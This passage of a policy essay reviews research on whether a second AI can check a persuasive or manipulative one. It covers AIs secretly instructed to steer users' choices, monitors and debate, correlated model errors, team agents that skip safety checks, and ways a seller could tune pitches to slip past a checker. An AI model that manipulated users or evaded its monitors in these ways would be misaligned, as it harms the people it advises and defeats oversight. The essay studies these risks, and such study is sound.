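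The doctor who performs the abortion may not do the counselling, and the authorities may not recognise a centre whose organisational or financial ties to a clinic might give it a material interest in abortions going ahead. This is close to the test of independence that Maryland needed, and the authorities apply it before a centre can issue certificates. The test guards only against a material interest in abortions going ahead, so a church that opposes abortion can run a recognised centre, as long as its counsellors keep the outcome open and issue the certificate. Around 2000, most of the Catholic Church's centres stopped issuing certificates at the pope's insistence, because the certificates made abortions possible. Lay Catholics set up their own association to continue the work.

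Counselling is free, and the woman can remain anonymous. She can also choose among centres with different outlooks, so she is less likely to be stuck with a counsellor who preaches at her. Anonymity makes the system hard to evaluate, because researchers can't easily find out what clients decided or compare them with women who had no counselling.

In 2024 a commission appointed by the German government recommended making early abortion lawful. Members of parliament from several parties then introduced a bill that would have done this and abolished the three-day wait, but kept counselling compulsory. The bill never came to a final vote and lapsed when a new parliament convened after the February 2025 election.

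## Using a second AI to check a persuasive one: the experiments

A second surgeon knows about as much as the first, and a solicitor can usually follow a husband's case for a guarantee. But an AI system that someone asks about giving up a pension may argue better than that person or any adviser they could afford. A second AI might be able to follow and challenge its arguments. None of the rules in the earlier sections requires anyone to consult a second AI, so the evidence comes from experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

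The experiments have to show that people decide better with a second AI, which is harder than showing that they resist the persuasive one. A person who rejects everything an AI recommends is safe from manipulation but loses its good advice.

### How persuasive AI has become

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models told to change their minds about a political issue. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

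Whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

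In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and earned bonuses for success, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

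In the same study, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt the other side had made things up.

The effect on opinions shrank from about 13 points to 2 within five to ten months. This is somewhat reassuring for politics, but it does little to protect someone who signs a pension transfer the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

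Other studies come closer to personal decisions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, participants divided about $1,000 in hypothetical money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to an AI secretly instructed to favour one fund, while others read cards slanted the same way. The AI reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and more of the people who talked to it staked a small bonus on their choice. Results were mixed in a similar task about food supplements.

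Some of the AIs had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear and guilt, while others had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. The manipulative AIs were better at strengthening people's existing preferences about the funds, but not significantly better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. A checker that looks only for manipulative language could therefore miss much of the influence.

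Advice from an AI doesn't always change what people do with their money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Some discussed the decision first with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave. The fundraising AI had instructions to get a donation, which may explain why it did so much better.

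### A second opinion after the first

The simplest check is to show people the first AI's recommendation together with someone else's, then let them decide. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tried this by asking participants to judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer for every review and was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw a second answer, which the researchers attributed either to another participant or to another AI, although crowd workers had supplied all the second answers.

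People who saw a second opinion followed the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the two effects roughly cancelled out and accuracy did not change significantly. In the next, with 516 people, accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. It made little difference whether people thought the second opinion came from a person or an AI.

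The quality of the second opinions was probably part of the problem. In one group, they agreed with the AI on only six of the 20 reviews. Because the AI was right on 15, the second opinions could have been right on at most 11, which is little better than a coin toss. Participants still trusted the AI less whenever the second opinion disagreed with it.

In a third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked rejected more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only in the group where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This is a small point against making advice compulsory, since people seem to have some idea of when they need help. The point may not apply when the AI is persuasive, because someone the AI has convinced has no reason to ask.

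Adding more advisers helps up to a point. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants heard from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time. Small panels led to better predictions than a single adviser, but larger ones brought no further improvement. When the advisers all agreed, people tended to follow them even when they were wrong. A single dissenter reduced this pressure, but widespread disagreement confused people. (How much the agreement of several AIs proves depends on whether they make the same mistakes.)

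The AIs in these two studies made ordinary mistakes and were not trying to mislead anyone. In the film-review experiments, the first AI gave only a brief verdict, with no argument for the second adviser to answer.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

Suppose, with invented figures, that people accept 60% of an AI's bad recommendations and 80% of its good ones. When they also hear from a second AI, they accept 35% of the bad ones and 65% of the good ones. The second opinion then prevents 25 mistakes for every 100 bad recommendations and causes 15 for every 100 good ones.

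Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the first AI is right. If *p* is the share of its recommendations that are good, the share of correct decisions is:

- without a second opinion, 0.80*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*), which equals 0.40 + 0.40*p*
- with a second opinion, 0.65*p* + 0.65(1 − *p*), which is always 0.65.

The second opinion helps overall only if the first AI is right less than 62.5% of the time. The share of correct decisions rises from 60% to 65% if the first AI is right half the time, but falls from 76% to 65% if it is right 90% of the time.

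This treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Someone who wrongly refuses to sell an injury settlement keeps the payments and can usually sell later, while someone who wrongly sells may permanently lose most of the value. If accepting bad advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the second opinion helps when 25*k*(1 − *p*) is greater than 15*p*. With *k* at 5, it helps if the first AI is right less than about 89% of the time. With *k* at one-fifth, as might be the case for advice to have a lifesaving operation, it helps only if the first AI is right less than 25% of the time.

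A second opinion could avoid this trade-off if it helped people tell good advice from bad instead of just making them more cautious, but this has proved difficult. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The more detailed versions changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them recognise its mistakes. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

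### Two AIs debating before a human judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

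In the early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes in the 2023 consultancies happened because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. Later researchers found that when there was no hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting judges answer on their own.

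Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each session had four steps.

1. The judge read a claim about the disease, decided whether it was true and recorded how confident they were.
2. One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, both citing sources.
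3. The judge could question either debater, and the exchange continued for three rounds.
4. The judge gave a final answer.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. Judges with mainstream views were about 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with a single adviser. For sceptical judges, the advantage was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

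The average for the single adviser combines two very different results. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time with a truthful adviser and 37% of the time with a misleading one. Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a misleading adviser argued against it. Debate, at 70%, was far better than a misleading adviser but clearly worse than a truthful one. This follows from the design, because one side of a debate always argues for the false answer, even when the person would otherwise have heard only from a truthful AI.

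Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure scientific and technological topics. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who heard a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a single adviser. The rise was statistically significant, but the judges were choosing between two answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The two groups also started about 10 points apart, which makes them hard to compare.

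Combining the votes of several judges, and giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. That could be useful for supervising AI, but someone deciding whether to sign a guarantee doesn't have several judges to consult. In another condition, people who had read a debate then discussed the question with two AIs, each assigned to one side. Their accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

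The truthful side also may not have much of a natural advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that AI assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones, and they did slightly better with the false ones. Those assistants had no opponent, so the result doesn't refute the case for debate. But because the truth doesn't seem to be more convincing by itself, any benefit from debate has to come from the exchange between the two sides.

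Debate may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which debate worked better than three other ways of overseeing a stronger system. However, all four methods worked less often as that system became stronger relative to its overseer.

Both recent debate studies used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. A debate could settle what a prenuptial agreement would leave someone with after ten years of marriage, but it is less clear what it would mean for a debater to be right about whether to sign.

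### An assistant that checks during the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a mandated adviser. A person discusses a decision with one AI while a second, the "warden", reads the conversation. After each message from the first AI, the warden either sends the person private advice or stays silent. The person then replies, and decides after about ten turns. Like a solicitor under *Etridge*, the warden can warn the person but can't stop them from going ahead.

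The researchers gave 120 people four decisions each. In two of them, chosen at random, the first AI had a hidden goal. In the investment task, for example, participants chose between three simulated funds with the help of an AI broker. The dishonest version steered them towards a worse fund with a high broker's fee, an incentive similar to contingent charging, which rewarded pension advisers for recommending transfers. In the other tasks, the dishonest AI tried to get them to hire the weaker of two candidates, propose a risky business strategy or give it access to their personal files.

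The dishonest AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was largest in the investment task, at 45 percentage points, and smallest in the hiring task, at 19 points, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people less likely to make the right choice with an honest AI, by 8.6 points on average. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation, which reinforced some people's existing nervousness about losses. In the hiring task, it too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates as steering. Some of the caution was harmless, because people who refused an honest AI access to a whole folder usually offered to send the particular files it needed.

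The warden was a weaker model than the AI it was checking. This is encouraging because a lender or broker may well be able to afford a better AI than its customer can. To test this further, the researchers ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which AI models played the customers. Dishonest AIs succeeded in 34.7% of the conversations without a warden, 13.5% of those with a weak warden and 10.8% of those with a warden as capable as they were.

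Those simulations are weaker evidence than the experiment with people, because no single model predicted people's decisions well when the researchers compared the two. Telling the stand-ins to be sceptical also worked nearly as well as some of the wardens, so part of the benefit may come from general suspicion. The experiment with people has limits too, since its participants were 30 years old on average and the funds were imaginary. The dishonest AI also couldn't read the warden's advice, so it had little chance to adapt, unlike the human advisers who exaggerated more when they expected a second opinion.

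Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a simpler checker on 150 people. Participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that was scripted to use manipulative tricks, such as flattery and favouring a particular brand. A separate AI monitored the conversation and gave warnings through an animated dog on the screen.

When the warnings appeared at the moment of the trick, people followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without any warnings. Three other versions had no significant effect. Two explained the tricks beforehand, and the third gave the same timely warnings but also made people write a response. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller benefits. These figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't measure whether people also rejected more good advice.

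Participants could also flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The group that followed less of the bad advice was no better at flagging them than the others. A form asking clients whether anyone had manipulated them would therefore miss most cases, even when a good checker had protected the client.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a similar tool, an interface that explains an AI's emotional tactics and incentives during the conversation. The paper identifies the design problem as making manipulation visible without "encouraging indiscriminate distrust".

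Telling people what the first AI is for might be cheaper than providing a second one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. In the experiments with jars of coins, disclosure backfired because advisers who knew about it exaggerated more. The chatbot couldn't do this because it had no information about which people had been warned. A company that must disclose its chatbot's purpose will know that every customer has been warned, and can adjust the chatbot accordingly.

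### How often the first AI has to be wrong

The arithmetic from the invented example also applies to real results. The table shows how many mistakes each check prevented per 100 cases when the first AI was wrong or dishonest, and how many it added when the first AI was right or honest. The last column is based on the assumption that all mistakes are equally serious.

| Check | Mistakes prevented per 100 bad cases | Mistakes added per 100 good cases | Helps if the first AI is good less than |
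|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 25 | 15 | 62.5% of the time |
| Debate instead of a single adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 33 | 14 | 70% |
| Warden with human participants (Wachowiak and colleagues) | 35 | 9 | 80% |
| Warden with AI stand-ins (Wachowiak and colleagues) | 22 | 15 | 60% |

These thresholds are rough. The studies were fairly small, and the first AI was wrong or dishonest about half the time. People who rarely encounter a dishonest AI might trust it more, and might pay less attention to a warden that has raised many false alarms.

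Still, based on these figures, running a warden all the time would probably be a bad idea. If 95% of an AI's recommendations are honest, a warden as good as the one in the human experiment would prevent about 18 mistakes and cause about 82 for every 1,000 recommendations. It would be worth having only if the mistakes it prevented were nearly five times as harmful as the ones it caused.

Requiring a check by a second AI probably isn't justified for everyday questions. It easily could be when someone is about to give up a guaranteed pension or offer their home as security, because they may never be able to undo the decision. AI advice is also likely to be honest less often when the AI belongs to a company that profits if the person agrees. Both points favour requiring a check before a few grave decisions, as the laws on human advisers do, and leaving it optional otherwise.

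## Whether a second AI is independent of the first

The researchers who tested the AI warden chose it themselves, paid for it and gave it no stake in what participants decided. Outside a laboratory, someone else would do these things. If a law required banks to offer customers a second AI opinion, a bank could run both AIs. The second might then be no more independent of the bank than Charles Smith was of Access Funding.

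### Who builds, pays for and answers for the checker

The tests of independence that the Maryland cases suggested also work for an AI, but some are harder to apply. A client can ask who employs a lawyer, but two AI assistants with different names and owners may run on the same model, and a customer can't easily tell. Mills (2026) warns in *The Mills Review*, a report to the FCA on AI in consumer finance, that shared reliance on similar models could create common points of failure across the financial system.

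An AI check should be easier to pay for than a lawyer. Someone selling an injury settlement could probably afford a chatbot before the money arrives, so the buyer would have no reason to pay for it. But an assistant that is free to the customer needs another source of income. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing on the Mills Review by the law firm Freshfields, reports an industry concern that AI providers could earn commissions or referral fees by offering comparisons outside the regulated market. A checker funded this way has much the same incentive that contingent charging gave pension advisers.

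The customer should also choose the second AI without the first one's help. A persuasive AI that suggests where to get a second opinion is steering the customer, as Access Funding's salespeople did.

An AI that is loyal to the client but reads only the sales conversation may have as little information about the client's position as the solicitor in *Inche Noriah* had. It also needs the contract and details of the client's finances, preferably from the client, because an interested party can leave out inconvenient facts.

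If the checker is wrong, any claim has to be against a company because, as Mills notes, AI systems have no legal personality in Britain. In research for the review, around 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, with little awareness that the formal routes to compensation wouldn't apply.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second opinion

A second AI with no ties to the first can still be nearly useless as a check if it makes the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation between the two AIs' errors, written ρ. It is 0 when one AI's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 when both get exactly the same questions wrong.

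Suppose two AIs each err on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the questions. If each has an error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the share on which both err is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two AIs are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 13.6%, of cases. For someone the first AI has misled, the chance that the second will miss the mistake is therefore 13.6% divided by 20%, or 68%, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

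Agreement between two AIs is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose each AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, about 6% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.6, about 16% would be wrong, which is only slightly better than the 20% from asking one AI. Yet Tsuchiya and Baba found that people rely more on AI advisers that agree.

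Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two AIs with different error rates:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the checker errs on 10% of questions and the correlation stays at 0.6, the checker misses 46% of the first AI's mistakes. If both AIs still err on 20% of questions but the correlation falls to 0.3, it misses 44%. In this example, halving the checker's error rate helps about as much as halving the correlation.

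### How much the mistakes overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

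The 60% from Kim and colleagues is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, whereas the correlation of 0.6 in the example describes whether two models err on the same questions. The difference matters to someone seeking a second opinion, because two AIs that are wrong in different ways will disagree, which is a warning.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers, and the judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a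 multiple-choice test, at 51% against 41%.

The models in both studies are now old, but results from 2026 are not much more encouraging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops, and *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from several laboratories on 41 questions. The last column of the table applies the formula to their results, assuming that both AIs err 20% of the time.

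| Source | Task | Error correlation | First AI's mistakes that the second would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Judging how two sentences relate | 0.39 | 51% |
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product data | 0.53 in the same family, 0.34 across families | 62%, 47% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Answering questions from documents | 0.43, or 0.21 after provisional rescoring | 54%, 37% |
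| Gorbett and colleagues | Telling true claims from false ones | 0.36 in the same family, 0.26 across families | 49%, 41% |

A second AI would therefore catch perhaps half of the first one's mistakes, rather than the 80% it would catch if their errors were independent. That is still a useful check, but people who assume that two AIs are unlikely to be wrong together will trust it too much. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. The nine models' votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

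The evidence closest to legal advice comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right less often (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 chose the right answer, but someone without the answer key can't tell which model to believe.

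The overlap in errors isn't always large. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12, compared with about 0.90 among most of the other models. Some overlap also doesn't mean the advisers are dependent, because any two advisers will tend to err on hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement counts as too much depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

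### Whether different makers or prompts help

Getting the second AI from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models, reading their judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, and the accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

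Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had the same difficulty separating the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one. The study planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by fresh copies of the AI that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the mixed pair's advantage may just reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than the original AI reviewing its own work.

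Rewording the instructions seems to make a second AI very little more independent. Kohli found about two effective votes whichever prompt the judges received, and *SynthAVE* concludes that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the model family. Using the same model twice can also let more errors through. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model it tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself.

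Choosing models for their measured differences may work better than choosing by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models from 20 providers structured their answers to ordinary chat prompts, then picked groups of five models that differed most from one another. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by equally capable groups. Few consumers could select models this way themselves.

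It is unclear whether different training data would help more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and suggested that overlapping training data may be one reason. But all the major developers train on large parts of the public internet, so there may be few models different enough to test the idea.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

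A second AI can also fail because it doesn't check the first one's work, even when it is capable of doing so. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents were asked to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals for these patients, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

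In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases in the test than a single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so the gap doesn't always grow with a model's capability.

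Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some treated the problem as outside their assignment. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. Something similar happened in Maryland, where Smith and the judges could each rely on the other.

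Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did a group chat, or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any part of it.

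These teams were quite unlike a persuader and a checker, because the agents shared a goal and were building one thing together. A warden builds nothing and has only one job, so it is more like the safety lead than the coders, which is encouraging. But the safety lead could fix what it found, while a warden can only warn. The reviewers' failure is also a bad sign, because checking was their job too. The finding probably applies best to a company that adds a checker to its own sales system, where each component can leave the customer's interests to another. A written list of what the checker must establish, like Lord Nicholls's core minimum for solicitors, seems a sensible precaution. All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

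### A persuader that prepares for the checker

An AI that knows a second AI will check its advice can undermine the check in advance. It could tell the customer that the second AI always advises caution, or make only accurate statements while leaving out the fact that matters.

A company can also test its sales pitches on an AI checker before using them on customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a widely used checker catches 70% of misleading pitches, and a company with its own access to it tests ten different ones. If the checker's misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one pitch gets through is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the company can then use that pitch on everyone. A pension salesman could not rehearse this way against his client's solicitor. The warden experiment didn't test this kind of rehearsal.

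An AI checker from another company may add little for one customer, but if different customers use different checkers, a seller can't tune one pitch to get past all of them. This is a better argument for variety than the figures on overlapping mistakes.

People may also get used to following the second AI, which would give whoever controls it the influence that the first one had, and probably more trust. Adding a third AI to watch the second would raise the same problem. Having two AIs debate avoids relying on either, but in the COVID-19 experiment people did worse with a debate than with one truthful adviser. A rule could instead limit the second AI to listing what is false or missing, without making a recommendation. It would then have less room to steer people, but it would also be less useful to someone who understands the deal and is signing under pressure.

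### Evidence that a person can verify

The strongest answer to these worries is that checking a claim can be easier than making one. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how even a copy of the same model can catch a mistake by concentrating on one claim, looking up the source and comparing several attempts that contradict one another. The warden, too, protected people from an AI more capable than itself.

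*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak checker, could not identify the errors in stronger models' answers to difficult mathematics problems. A misleading case for a pension transfer is probably easier to follow than advanced mathematics, but a customer's free assistant may still miss the flaws in one written by a large firm's best model.

A checker can also point to evidence that people can verify for themselves, so they don't have to trust the checker. A written offer from a second buyer would have helped S.K. in Maryland, and the text of the mortgage would have helped Mrs O'Brien, whoever pointed it out. Such documents are also independent of the two AIs' mistakes, although both AIs may misread them. As *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* argues, a citation helps only if the reader can open the source independently.

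Gorbett and colleagues describe another test that needs no expert, which is to ask both AIs about a statement and then, separately, about its opposite. An AI that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their experiments, this exposed between 5% and 78% of the false claims that both AIs had accepted. Passing the test is not much reassurance, because an AI that is consistently wrong also passes.

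None of this settles questions of judgement. An AI can find out what an annuity would cost, but it can't look up whether a particular steelworker should give up a guaranteed income to leave more to his children.

### Whether an AI can be the mandated adviser

An AI can't be the adviser under any of the rules in the earlier sections, which require a lawyer, a doctor, a certified counsellor or some other qualified person or regulated firm. Section 48 comes closest to allowing one, because the FCA regulates financial activities whatever technology a firm uses. A pension firm could presumably let an AI prepare much of its advice, but the firm would remain accountable and would still need a qualified transfer specialist. A general-purpose chatbot with no regulated firm responsible for it would not qualify.

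A solicitor's certificate is valuable largely because the solicitor is liable for the advice, so a badly advised wife can at least try to sue. An AI could produce the same certificate in seconds, but it would be worth little unless a company agreed to pay for mistakes. According to Freshfields, the Mills Review expects that a regulated firm will probably ask for human confirmation at every step if it can't tell who is responsible for losses caused by an outside AI agent.

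A law could let an AI give the advice and have a lawyer approve it, which would be cheaper than an hour of the lawyer's time. But Smith's letters show how little a signature can certify. The Mills Review is also sceptical of this kind of oversight unless the human reviewer has the right information and can challenge what the AI produced.

British regulators have not yet decided how to treat chatbots that give something close to financial advice. Regulated firms complain that they can't offer the personalised help that unregulated AI tools already provide. The Mills Review, published in July 2026, recommends that the FCA start examining, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI for decisions about pensions, mortgages and debt. If the FCA agrees, that work should begin by early January 2027. The review does not recommend AI-specific regulation.

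The nearest thing to a proposal for an independent AI adviser is the last of the seven recommendations in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a "trusted public-interest AI-enabled financial capability service". PwC describes its purpose as supporting free, trusted information and guidance, which suggests that it would inform people rather than recommend or approve what they do. A public service should have less reason than a bank's assistant to favour a sale. But none of the seven recommendations would require anyone to consult an AI before a high-stakes decision, and the review presents all of them only for the FCA's board to consider. If most people came to rely on one public checker, every seller could practise its pitch on the same system, and a single mistake in it could mislead all of its users at once.
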